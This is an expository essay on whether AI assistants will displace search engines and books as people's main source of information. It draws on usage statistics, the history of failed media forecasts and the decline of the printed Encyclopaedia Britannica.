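# Whether AI assistants will become the main way people get information, and what that would do to books

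## What would it mean for AI assistants to be the main channel of information?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that answers questions in conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022; others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Many people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a reference book or a better-informed friend, and regulators have begun to treat them accordingly. In August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the same legal category as the biggest search engines, which have extra duties under the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*).

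Some writers expect assistants to become the main way people get information, at the expense of search engines and books. That forecast combines several predictions, some of which could come true while others fail. Separating them requires a few terms and a rough idea of how assistants work.

### Channel and source

A channel is how information reaches a person. A source is the person, document or dataset where the information originates. When someone finds a recipe through Google, Google is the channel and the cook who wrote the recipe is the source.

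Information scientists have often used "source" and "channel" as synonyms, as Agarwal (2011) found in *Information Source and its Relationship with the Context of Information Seeking Behavior*. He took from an earlier paper a scheme that separates content, source and channel. Several sources can hold the same content, and the channel is the way it travels from one of them to the receiver. But he merged source and channel in his own classification because a person looking for information may not tell them apart. His five types are face-to-face talk, phone or online chat, email or forums, books, and online information. An AI assistant doesn't fit comfortably into any of them, because it is impersonal, like the search engines and websites in his scheme, but replies in real time, which only people do in his scheme.

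The confusion affects what people believe. Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011), in *Source cues in online news*, gave 231 people a news story and varied the credibility of both the outlet that delivered it and the original source. Readers who cared about the topic weighed both, while those who cared little went mainly by the outlet. The experiment predates assistants by a decade, but if the pattern carries over, a casual user will judge an answer mainly by how much they trust ChatGPT, rather than by who first established the fact.

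Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models, like writing, print and internet search, give people access to information that others created. On this view, an assistant is mainly a channel. But an assistant also composes its own sentences, so it can introduce an error that no source contains, and when it works out something new, it is itself the source. For most everyday questions, though, somebody has already written down the answer, and the assistant passes it on to the person asking.

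### How an assistant produces an answer

Assistants answer either from memory or with the help of a search, and they draw on books and web pages at a different stage in each case.

An assistant answering from memory draws only on what its model learned in training. The technical chapter of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training with lines from novels. The model starts as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. The developer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. If the text is a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England", training adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more likely after "There are few", and does the same for each later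 token in the passage. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text, then trains the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions.

When a user asks a question, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one of the more likely tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model doesn't look anything up at any stage. For example, a model trained on Dickens will very probably continue "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" with "foolishness".

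When an AI assistant answers from memory, anything it draws from a book comes from its training text. Developers prize books because they are edited and dense with facts. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a dataset that Google researchers described in 2022, in which four million books made up about a fifth of the text by size. Developers clean the text before training, which sometimes removes the author's name or the copyright notice. AI companies told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to models that reproduce passages word for word. Both can be right about different passages, since a model may learn anything from a loose pattern to an exact string. When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it gave "green" a 20% chance of coming next. It gave each later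 word a probability above 90%. An answer from memory can therefore pass on what a book contains without linking back to it. The model may name the book, but it produces the name as it produces everything else, by predicting likely words.

AI search adds a step in which the system retrieves web pages when a user asks a question, and the model writes an answer from them. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office, a user asks Claude which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes several short queries, a search engine runs them, and the system pulls the full text of the top results, from CBS, Billboard and others. The system then adds that text to the user's question, and the model continues from the longer prompt, token by token as before. Training still shapes how the model reads the pages and phrases the answer.

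The assistant writes its own search queries, which can differ a good deal from what the user typed. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, run a narrower search about one compound. Google describes a similar method for AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The system splits a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and merges the results into a single response with links. AI search can therefore read a whole web page when the user asks a question, and it usually links to the page, though the citations are sometimes wrong. It can read a printed book only if the text is online where the search can reach it. Otherwise the assistant has to rely on reviews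 and summaries of the book, or on whatever the model learned in training.

Users may not notice whether an answer draws on a web search. ChatGPT can start a search by itself when a question seems to need current information, and it answers many other questions without searching.

### First stop, last stop, replacement

"Assistants will be the main channel" can mean that people will habitually go to them first, which depends heavily on the subject. Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 3,560 US adults, 28% said they typically go first to a search engine and 1% to an AI chatbot. But breaking news is one of the least favourable subjects for an assistant, and people who already use chatbots can have quite different habits. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 24%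 of those who use chatbots for news said one reason was that chatbots are the first place they go for most things.

A stronger claim is that people will read the assistant's answer and look no further. Shi and colleagues examined records of the web pages that a panel of US households opened on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users went on to an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. This comparison somewhat overstates how much more often people stop at ChatGPT's answer. Many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting a letter or doing a calculation, and a session is a different unit from a query. The records also can't link a visit to ChatGPT if the user read the answer and later typed the site's address.

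The strongest claim is that assistants will replace the other forms altogether. For that to happen, heavy use of assistants must cause people to use search engines and books less, which in economists' terms would make assistants a substitute. Assistants could equally be a complement, which increases use of the other forms. If someone asks an assistant for the best short history of the Ottoman Empire and then buys the book, the assistant was their first source and the publisher gained a sale. Assistants might also answer many questions that nobody would otherwise have looked up, which would take nothing from older channels. Google's own account suggests that search is not losing use. Mohan (2026), a vice president at the company, reports in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that total queries are at a record high and gives the new AI features as the leading reason.

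### What to count

Even once the claim is settled, "main" still needs a measure. Researchers can count the people a channel reaches, the questions people ask it or the time they spend with it, or they can ask people to name their main source.

Imagine one person's week.

| Channel | Uses | Minutes | Share of uses | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 20 questions | 40 | 56% | 12% |
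| Web search | 15 searches | 45 | 42% | 14% |
| Book | 1 book | 240 | 3% | 74% |

The assistant is this person's main channel by number of uses. It comes last by time spent, slightly behind web search, and the book takes nearly three-quarters of the week's 325 minutes. The number of people reached doesn't distinguish the channels, because each reached only this person.

The main channel can differ depending on whether we count people, questions or time. Suppose that in one week, 100 people each spend 30 minutes making 10 web searches. Sixty of them also spend 40 minutes each asking an assistant 20 questions, and 25 spend 240 minutes each reading a book. Search reaches the most people, all 100. The assistant gets the most questions, with 1,200 against 1,000 searches. Books take up the most time, with 6,000 minutes against 3,000 for search and 2,400 for the assistant.

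Real figures also vary with the measure used. Across the countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2026, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news every week, but only 1% called them their main source of news.

Each measure has its own bias, too. Counting questions gives a request for a word's meaning the same weight as a request for a reading plan, and the units differ between services. By Mohan's figures, AI Mode queries are three times as long as ordinary ones, so one may replace several ordinary searches. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. Shi and colleagues point out that this figure counted only requests that triggered a web search, so it left out every question ChatGPT answered without one.

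Measuring time spent has the opposite problem, because it gives faster sources lower scores, while a long novel scores well partly because of its length. In the Reuters Institute survey, 39% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so because it is faster. An assistant that cut every look-up from three minutes to one would be more useful but would look less important on this measure.

Asking people to name their main source raises the problem of channels and sources again, and it also relies on their memory. Search and assistants have also become harder to tell apart. Google now places a machine-written summary, the AI Overview, above many of its results, and in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they ever read such summaries. Someone who tells a pollster "I googled it" may have read only text that a language model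 wrote. Suppose the person in the invented week read only the summary in 6 of the 15 searches. Counting those as assistant use changes the tally from 20 against 15 to 26 against 9, though the person has done nothing differently.

Regulators have faced the same problem in judging which news outlets matter most. In *Measuring media plurality*, the UK communications regulator Ofcom acknowledges that no perfect measure of an outlet's impact exists. It looks at several indicators together, including how many people an outlet reaches and whether its audience also gets news elsewhere. The same approach suits assistants, and any claim that they are or are not the main channel should specify the measure used.

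### Four jobs that books do

In *Vegetal and Mineral Memory*, a lecture at the new library of Alexandria, the novelist and scholar Umberto Eco (2003) divided books into those to be consulted, such as encyclopaedias and handbooks, and those to be read from the first page to the last. He expected electronic text to make the first kind obsolete and saw no reason to regret it. He expected the second kind to survive, because people read carefully to reflect as well as to get information. His lecture also touches on two other uses of books, which need separate treatment.

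Looking up facts is the use of books most vulnerable to AI assistants, though reference books had lost much of it to the web well before ChatGPT arrived. Eco's example is checking whether Napoleon could have met Kant. In print, that meant consulting two volumes of an encyclopaedia and perhaps two biographies, and taking notes to compare the dates. A reader can now find out by asking an assistant one question.

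A textbook or manual teaches a skill by putting things in order and making the learner work through them. Eco thought people would always want a printed handbook to learn a computer program, a prediction that has not held up well. Unlike a printed page, an assistant can explain a step again in other words or look at the learner's own mistake. Whether people learn as much that way needs testing, and quick answers could well get in the way of practice.

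Some books carry a long argument or story, and Eco called the normal way of reading them the "detective story way", in which the reader follows the investigation until the culprit is revealed. An assistant can reveal the culprit in a sentence, but that is worth very little to anyone who wanted to read the novel. A philosophical treatise is similar, since its author wants the reader to see how each question leads to the next. A summary gives the conclusion and drops most of the reasons for believing it. Still, some people who would once have read the treatise only wanted the conclusion, and a summary may be enough for them.

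**Keeping a fixed public record.** Eco described libraries as the most important way of keeping our collective wisdom. They can do this because a printed edition has the same words for everybody, so one reader can cite page 112 and a stranger can check it forty years later. An assistant's answers vary by design. It picks among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can get different wording each time. Personal details can also change the content. OpenAI explains that if ChatGPT has saved in its memory that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones there. That is useful for choosing dinner, but two people who ask the same question about a war or a medicine may get different accounts and have no common text to argue over. An assistant can point to the public record and depends on it for training, but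 somebody else has to keep that record.

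## Why do some people expect assistants to displace search and books, and why do others doubt it?

After ChatGPT's release in 2022, some people predicted the end of web search, and the research firm Gartner soon forecast how much it would decline and by when. For almost three years these predictions looked wrong. Battelle (2025) notes in *Is AI Killing Search Marketing?* that Google kept about 90% of search activity during that time. But he thought the situation had changed in the two months before he wrote, and he quoted Hemingway's line about going bankrupt gradually and then suddenly.

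Other writers have since been blunter. Muir (2026), in *There can be no doubting it now*, declared Google dead and blamed AI. Talking Points Memo's *The End of Search* says Google, once a foundation of the open web, has turned decisively against it. In November 2026 Kyle Chayka predicted in the New Yorker that we will end up with "an internet both generated and traversed by bots", a line Culpepper (2026) quoted for Nieman Lab in *The death knell of digital search*. At that point, he wrote, it will no longer matter how annoying people find it to look for information. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, is more cautious. He calls Google's future far from certain but marvels that a few typed words, even on an obscure subject, usually bring up the right link.

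All of them are writing about search. Their reasoning extends to books, though, at least to the ones people open to find something out.

### The argument for displacement

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. People who open a web page or a reference book mostly want the information in it, and would skip the text if they could.
2. An assistant gives them that information, fitted to their question, in less time than they would need to find and read a text.
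3. People form their habits of looking things up when young, and children are now forming theirs around assistants.

In *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi argues that people want answers and that web pages are just a means of getting information. He used to ask a search engine how to balance the wheels of his car and then read a page about it. Now a chatbot gives him detailed instructions and he never sees the page. He is surely right about questions like that, since nobody reads a page on wheel balancing for its own sake. His argument is weaker for a review that someone opens because they trust the reviewer, or a cookery blog that they enjoy for the writing.

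AI companies promote their products as a way to save time. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told a news industry congress that users increasingly prefer quick, conversational answers to an "inefficient list of ten blue links", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Google promised that its AI "will do the Googling for you". Matteo Wong collected such promises in an Atlantic essay, excerpted in beSpacific's *The Death of Search*. He wrote that the new products cite their sources, but "not clicking on those links is the entire point".

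Suppose a tenant wants to know how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. With a search engine, she opens three pages, notices that one covers another country and one is out of date, and finds the answer in nine minutes. An assistant answers in one minute. If she then spends three minutes reading the page it cites, she still saves more than half her time. If she doesn't, she saves eight minutes but skips the kind of checking that caught the outdated page. Compared with reading a book, an assistant saves much more time, perhaps taking five minutes instead of four hours, but the person who reads the book learns far more, unless they wanted only one fact.

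People who keep typing questions into Google may also become assistant users without deciding to. Chow (2026), in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, describes how Google has made it easier to move from search results into a conversation with AI. Its new search bar returns AI-written answers where the links used to be, according to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*.

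The premise about habits has the weakest support. In *The Form of the Book*, Phillips and Kovač reassure readers by quoting the novelist Haruki Murakami, who thinks that the habit of reading usually takes hold when we are very young and is then hard to dislodge. That is less reassuring about people who never pick up the habit. There is also a precedent from the early years of the web, when many computers came with Microsoft's encyclopaedia Encarta already installed. WritersServices' *Reference in the Internet age* reports that children who had grown up with the web preferred to use Google. But the people who learned to look things up on Google are adults now, and many of them use assistants, so early habits don't bind everyone for life. Habit may explain why some people change sooner than others, but it doesn't show how they will end up getting information.

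### The argument against

Assistants need the texts they might displace. In *How fast will AI replace the Web for decision-making?*, Josh Bernoff, a technology analyst who now advises authors, writes that AI would have no training data without the web, and that a model can't go out and gather news.

Vardi accepts the dependence but draws the opposite conclusion. If people stop visiting web pages, writers lose the motivation to publish, and developers then lose much of the text they train models on. Both men can be right about the facts, because the dependence would make full displacement harmful, but not unlikely. The tenant asking about her rent has no reason to visit a page just to keep people writing such pages in the future.

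The best-known argument that old media survive comes from a 1913 book about how news travelled in the ancient world. In it, Wolfgang Riepl, a classicist who edited a Nuremberg newspaper, remarked that once people have adopted a simple means of communication and found it useful, even the most advanced successor never replaces it completely and permanently, though the older means has to find other tasks. *100 Jahre Riepl'sches Gesetz* (Meier, 2014) recounts how media scholars turned what was nearly an aside into "Riepl's law" decades later. Riepl had called it a basic law only "as it were".

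Meier lists cases on both sides. The telephone didn't end letter-writing, and television didn't replace cinema, though it pushed cinemas to offer a more impressive experience. But town criers survive only as folklore, nobody sends telegraph messages, and early online services such as France's Minitel have vanished. So the law is false if taken literally. Even where it holds, it rules out very little. If one person in fifty still used printed reference books, Riepl would be right, and assistants could still be the main channel for everyone else. Bernoff's defence of the old media has the same weakness, since he expects the web, news outlets, broadcasters and books to remain viable for a long time, "possibly a decade".

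He is more persuasive about timing. His 1995 forecast of web advertising revenue in 2000 was too low by a factor of four. Analysts who predicted the move from television to streaming were about a decade too early. More than 15 years after Hulu and Netflix began streaming, half of TV viewing was still on broadcast and TV channels.

Hagen, in *Riepls Gesetz im Online-Zeitalter*, turned Riepl's remark into something that researchers could test. Writing in the late 1990s about the early internet, he separated substitution and complement effects from two other ways in which using one medium can change the use of another:

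- **Income.** Two media serve different purposes but compete for the same money. A family that pays for an AI subscription may buy fewer novels.
- **Time.** Two media compete for the same hours, even if both are free.

Hagen also argued that if assistants lead people to read more books, the extra hours must come from a third medium or from something other than media. Optimists tend to miss this condition.

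He then looked at a representative German survey of people aged 14 and over. Internet use barely affected the use of other media, with the consistent exception of regional subscription newspapers, which lost a little. Differences in media use between people who were online and people who weren't came mostly from their age, education and interests. He concluded that Riepl's law held for the internet for the time being, because the internet was too unlike the mass media in what it offered and people spent too little time on it. Neither reason applies to assistants and reference works today, since both answer the same questions and many people spend hours online every day.

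Hagen's approach suggests considering each use of a medium separately. Larsmo argues in *The temptations of the dinosaur theory* that media find niches rather than wiping each other out. The engineer John Lienhard similarly says that new technologies take over certain functions while old ones keep doing what they do best. This view fits the record better than Riepl's sentence because it allows for a medium like the telegraph, which lost its only function to another technology.

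Doubters also say that people read for reasons other than information. Phillips and Kovač, who study publishing, write that people give books as presents, display them, and use them to get away from screens after a day in an office. They add that people read novels to enter other minds, and that long texts train vocabulary and sustained attention. An assistant's summary provides none of this. The evidence on attention and learning needs separate examination, but the rest is hard to dispute.

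The case for books is much stronger for some books than for others. The Critic's *AI has not killed the author* cheerfully defends books. Its writer read *Ulysses* with ChatGPT open alongside, reading out the difficult passages and arguing with its commentary, so the assistant complemented the book. But the essay also complains that many non-fiction books are too long, too "waffly" and poor at conveying information to busy people, and suggests building assistants into them. Those readers could skip the book and use the assistant instead. Murakami is also confident about the novel, and refuses to worry as long as one person in twenty reads as he does. That would keep literature alive but would hardly make books a main source of information.

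### What became of earlier forecasts

The phonograph is the oldest rival to books in these forecasts. Before anyone had heard one, journalists were imagining storehouses of "bottled authors" in place of libraries, according to Cabinet's *Bottled Authors*. Octave Uzanne, a French bibliophile, developed the idea in "The End of Books", a story that Scribner's magazine published in 1894. The Public Domain Review's *Octave Uzanne's "The End of Books" (1894)* quotes a character called the Bibliophile, who argues that people with leisure grow daily more reluctant to tire themselves. Reading tires the eyes, the brain and the body, he says, and recorded sound would spare all three. He therefore predicts that authors will become "Narrators" and that every restaurant table will have its own collection of recordings.

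Uzanne's argument for recorded sound is very nearly the modern argument that assistants save effort. He was right that people would carry recordings around with them, but he underestimated what that required. Murphy (2003) notes in *Books Are Dead, Long Live Books* that Uzanne's portable cylinders would hold five or six hundred words, so a 90,000-word novel would have filled at least 150 of them. Phillips and Kovač report that audiobooks now outsell printed books in Sweden. But an audiobook delivers the author's whole text in order, so the author is still the source and still has something to sell. An assistant that summarises a book doesn't guarantee that the author will keep either position.

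Murphy traces similar alarms through the next decades. In 1919 the worry was that moving pictures lured children away from books. In 1925 a publisher complained that people have only so much leisure, and that an evening with a magazine and the radio leaves no time for a good book. This is Hagen's time effect, though the publisher still expected books to win in the end. In 1938 Arthur Train predicted in Harper's that the "man of 1988" would own few books and read them from tiny reels of film projected onto a screen.

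Thomas Edison told an interviewer in July 1913 that books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that film would change the school system completely within ten years. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces this and similar statements to their sources. By 1911 he was already planning to rent films to schools for eight dollars a week, and in 1912 he had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film. In 1922 he guessed that schoolbooks were 2% efficient and that film could reach 100%. In 1925 he admitted that film had become mainly entertainment and that educators had failed to respond, but he predicted that textbooks would last only another ten years.

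Edison was also selling the films, and *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes his confidence partly to that financial stake. OpenAI and Google have a financial stake too, so their descriptions of what users want call for the same caution. Video did become a large part of teaching, but teachers used it alongside textbooks. Phillips and Kovač note that when schools and universities did give up many printed products, they moved to digital content and services.

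In *The End of Books*, the American novelist Coover (1992) was partly reporting the enthusiasm of "avant-garde computer hackers" and their friends, who called print doomed. Coover taught a workshop at Brown University in hypertext fiction, stories made of linked fragments that readers could take in any order. He himself claimed that hypertext "both absorbs and totally displaces" print. A hypertext can include a printed text but can't itself be reproduced on paper. The same asymmetry holds for assistants, since a model can be trained on a library but a book can't contain a working model.

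Coover also noticed how quickly the technology aged. The system his students were writing on was expensive to maintain and clashed with Apple's new operating software, so Brown was already phasing it out. Within a decade he was describing the golden age of literary hypertext as over, and he blamed the web. Hypertext itself succeeded, because the web is built on it. It took over reference, where people want to jump from one item to another, but the novel stayed much the same.

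E-books came closest to a fair test of digital against printed books, and many people in the trade expected them to overtake print. Publishers also tried CD-ROMs, apps and "enhanced" editions with sound and video, but these cost a lot to make and sold too few copies at too low a price. According to Phillips and Kovač, the most successful format was the plain e-book that copies the printed page. It did well with keen readers of genre fiction, who find it cheap and convenient, but for most people "book" still means a printed one. E-books replace the paper and keep the text, so their failure to overtake print is weak evidence about AI assistants, which offer answers in place of the text.

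This is a poor record for forecasters, but the sample is biased. People remember Edison's prediction because it is funny, and *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* notes how often writers use it to get a laugh before mocking some newer technology. A correct forecast about town criers would not be retold this way. Still, each failed forecaster took something a new medium really did better, such as sparing the eyes or linking one passage to another, and assumed that readers wanted books only for that.

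### The printed encyclopaedia

A new medium has wiped out, or nearly wiped out, one kind of book, the printed encyclopedia. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, first published in 1768, had its best year in 1990, when salespeople sold sets door to door for $1,500 to $2,000. Sales then collapsed quickly.

| Year | Printed sets | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 117,000 to 120,000 sold | $650 million |
| 1994 | 51,000 sold | $453 million |
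| 1996 | 40,000 sold | |
| 2010 | 12,000 printed, the last run | |

The counts of sets come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Britannica for Sale* and from IEEE Spectrum, which give slightly different figures for 1990. The revenue and the size of the last print run come from Channick's *Encyclopaedia Britannica ends print run*.

People usually blame the decline of printed encyclopaedias on Encarta, which Microsoft released on CD-ROM in 1993. Microsoft had failed to license Britannica's text, then World Book's, and settled for Funk & Wagnalls, an encyclopaedia sold in supermarkets. It had once hoped to charge $1,000 or more for the disc. According to The Rumpus' *The Story of Encarta* (2009), such discs sold for $395 by the time Encarta was ready, and Microsoft dropped its price to $99 after a competitor undercut it. Many buyers paid nothing extra because the disc came with their computer.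 The Los Angeles Times (1999) explained that Microsoft could afford this because every computer sold meant another sale of Windows.

Britannica's costs made it hard to respond. A printed set cost $200 to $300 to produce and a CD-ROM about $1.50, according to a Tuck School of Business case study. Yet in 1994 the company charged $995 for its own disc and gave it free to anyone who bought the books. Capitalism Magazine's *How Encyclopedia Britannica Was Blown To Bits* (2000) says that executives did this to avert a revolt by the sales force, who earned their living selling the printed set. The owner put the company up for sale in 1995, and the investor Jacob Safra bought it for less than half its book value. In 1996 Britannica ended door-to-door selling and laid off about 2,500 salespeople.

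Greenstein (2017), in *The Reference Wars*, attributes the sharp fall in Britannica's book sales to competition from Encarta. He found that management understood the threat and had the technical skill to meet it, but that conflict between the old business and the new one held the company back. Joseph Esposito, who ran Britannica in the 1990s, told Tedium (2017) that the company turned Microsoft down twice, the second time because it had already decided that CD-ROMs were the wrong business for it.

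The timing also suggests that Encarta was only part of the cause. The number of sets sold fell by more than half between 1990 and 1994, and Encarta was on sale for only the last part of that period. Many parents seem to have bought a computer instead of the books. Little Green Footballs' *Wikipedia Didn't Kill Britannica. Windows Did*, which reposts a Wired article, quotes the historian Yoni Appelbaum as saying that Britannica was selling middle-class parents an educational edge for their children, and that the home computer took over that role. Britannica's own market research found that the typical owner opened a volume less than once a year. In Hagen's terms, much of the first collapse was an income effect, in which one expensive purchase for the children pushed out another.

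The printed Britannica had lost two-thirds of its sales by 1996, so Wikipedia, which started in 2001, can't have caused its fall. Wikipedia displaced Encarta, which had its best year in 2000. When Microsoft announced Encarta's closure in 2009, Wikipedia had 97% of US visits to online encyclopaedias and Encarta had 1.27%, according to The Register (2009). Britannica's president, Jorge Cauz, said in 2012 that the end of the printed edition had nothing to do with Wikipedia or Google. Fortune (2012) disputed this, but the sales figures suggest he was at least half right. Wikipedia probably did remove any chance of recovery. In one week around that time, it had more than 86 million US visits, while Britannica's site had about 455,000.

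People consulted encyclopaedias far more after the printed ones died out, because looking something up had become free and took a few seconds. Britannica sold about 7 million sets over its whole history. If every set still existed and its owner opened it once a year, that would make about 135,000 consultations a week, or one for every 640 visits to Wikipedia. The comparison is crude, since library copies got far more use than home copies and a Wikipedia visit can be a single glance.

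People used printed encyclopaedias mainly for one of the four jobs that books do, looking up facts, and they now do that elsewhere. They didn't use them to learn a trade or read a story. Printed encyclopaedias also served as a fixed public record, and that job was partly lost too. When Fortune's writer compared Britannica's article on mercantilism with Wikipedia's, he had to give the date and time of his comparison, to the minute, because the Wikipedia article might change. Channick quotes the English professor Matthew Kirschenbaum on another loss, the chance discoveries people make while flipping through a volume.

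Britannica's next move fits Riepl's argument. By 2012 the encyclopaedia brought in only 15% of the company's revenue, and most of the rest came from teaching materials sold to schools. World Book was still selling a printed set that year.

### How far assistants resemble Encarta

AI assistants most resemble Encarta in price and distribution. Microsoft could put Encarta on computers that people were buying anyway, and Google can put an assistant in a search box that people already use. An extra copy of Encarta cost almost nothing to make. Each answer from an assistant costs the provider something, but many users pay nothing.

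The encyclopaedia case also weakens the argument that assistants can't displace the texts they depend on. Encarta began as Funk & Wagnalls' text, and when Funk & Wagnalls stopped publishing in the late 1990s, Microsoft could continue Encarta because it had its own editors by then. Education Week (2003) reported that Microsoft had revised the database so heavily that industry observers considered Encarta its own product. It is less clear whether AI companies could do the same if their sources failed, since they rely on millions of authors rather than one supplier.

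Britannica protected its printed set by charging $995 for the disc version, whereas Google has put free AI answers above the links that made its fortune. If AI answers replace traditional search, Google may well be the company that supplies them, and its total number of queries could keep rising while fewer people read the pages those answers draw on.

Assistants have less of an advantage over web search than the Encarta disc had over the printed Britannica. A family could save well over $1,000 by choosing Encarta. Switching from Google to ChatGPT saves a few minutes and no money, so we should expect a slower and more uneven change, fastest for questions that are tedious to search. But Encarta could only supply articles, while an assistant can also explain, summarise and adapt information, so it can compete with manuals, textbooks and non-fiction books that stretch one idea over 250 pages.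 Novels and works of argument that people read for the reasoning have much less in common with encyclopaedias.

Books that resemble encyclopaedias are at risk long before they lose all their readers, because publishing has high fixed costs. Some 51,000 households, schools and libraries bought a set of Britannica in 1994, but its owner put the company up for sale the following year.

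## How many people already use assistants to find things out?

An older channel can fail while many people still use it, as the printed Britannica did, so the move to assistants is worth measuring even at an early stage. The published numbers seem to contradict each other, largely because they count different things. OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, and about half of American adults use a chatbot, yet only 1% of them prefer to get news from chatbots.

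### A fifth of Google

In early November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products for ChatGPT at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before. He also said it handled roughly one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. Fry counts a search whenever a user asks a question and ChatGPT goes to the web for it (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). His count leaves out requests to define a term or give simple instructions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%*, 2026). Fry said people increasingly use ChatGPT this way to look up a person, a place or a thing, and for questions about health and money, where they want current facts.

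Fry didn't say where he got the figure for Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes. The company may be about to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to choose a flattering number. Schwartz found the claim surprising because Google says its own volume is at a record.

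A rough calculation gives some reason for doubt. Google said in January 2025 that it handled 5 trillion searches a year, which Stox's *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume* converts to 13.7 billion a day. A fifth of that is about 2.7 billion a day, or 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. Search Engine Journal reported that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Unless people now write to ChatGPT much more often than they did then, some 60% of their messages would have to set off a web search. That is possible but seems high, since people also use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. OpenAI may have assumed a smaller number for Google.

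The count also depends on how OpenAI configures the product. The marketing-software firm Semrush tracked ChatGPT from October 2024 to February 2026 and found that the share of sessions using web search varied between 15% and 66.3%, MediaPost reports. The share fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI released many new models over the whole period, and a new model could multiply ChatGPT's "searches" even if people asked the same questions.

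Outside estimates are similar. Stox, who works for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, calculates that the 2.5 billion prompts ChatGPT received each day in July 2025 equaled 18% of Google's searches. He judges that 65% of ChatGPT use counts as search, which lowers the figure to 12%. The marketing firm Graphite puts ChatGPT at 20% of search-related traffic worldwide and 12% in the United States. Both firms do business with companies that worry about this shift, so they have a stake in these estimates too. Even 12% would be far more than Bing's share of the search market, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put at about 3% in 2023, despite more than a decade of effort by Microsoft.

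Graphite also estimates that mobile apps account for 83% of AI use worldwide and 75% in the United States. Studies of assistants that rely on desktop browsers, like the one by Shi and colleagues, therefore cover only a small and possibly unusual part of that use.

### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming studied 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025 in a working paper summarised by Tech Digest. They sorted conversations by purpose, so their count of information-seeking also includes questions that ChatGPT answers from memory. In July 2025, 24% of conversations were information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. Information-seeking, practical guidance and writing together made up 77% of the total.

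The share rose by ten points while the number of weekly users also rose, from 400 million in February 2025 to 700 million in July. The number of questions from people trying to find something out must therefore have grown much faster than the share did.

In July 2025, people still used ChatGPT to look for information much less than they used Google. Information-seeking made up 24% of ChatGPT conversations. If it made up the same share of the 18 billion messages sent each week, that is about 620 million messages a day, or 4.5% of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. The figure rises to 12% if one counts everything Stox regards as search, and to 18% if one counts every prompt.

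Most of that gap depends on whether how-to questions count as looking for information. Vardi's question about wheel balancing would probably count as practical guidance in the OpenAI study, though he wanted to find something out. That makes 4.5% too low for a comparison with web search or manuals. Google's total is too high, because it includes people who type a website's name just to get to the site.

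The study has a great advantage over surveys because it uses records of what people did rather than what they remember doing. But most of its researchers worked for OpenAI, it doesn't cover Gemini or Claude, and its data end before ChatGPT gained its latest 500 million weekly users, who may ask for different things. Fry's comment that people have "grown into" looking up people and places suggests that information-seeking has risen further, but he gave no percentage.

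### Who uses chatbots

Surveys can show how many people in a country use AI assistants, which company totals can't. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults about AI several times in 2026. The table draws on its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, and on three later pieces: Eddy (2026), *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*; Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*; and Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

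| US adults who say they... | Share |
|---|---|
| come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
| ever use an AI chatbot | 49% |
| use one to search for information | 42% |
| use one every day | 24% |
| use one for medical advice | 20% |
| get news from one at least sometimes | 15% |
| ask one about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| prefer chatbots as a way to get news | 1% |

The 49% who use chatbots compares with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Six in seven users search for information with them, the most common use that Pew asked about, ahead of work. But about half of users don't open a chatbot every day. Nearly everyone uses a search engine, a phone or a friend to settle some question each day, so many of these people must still use chatbots only occasionally.

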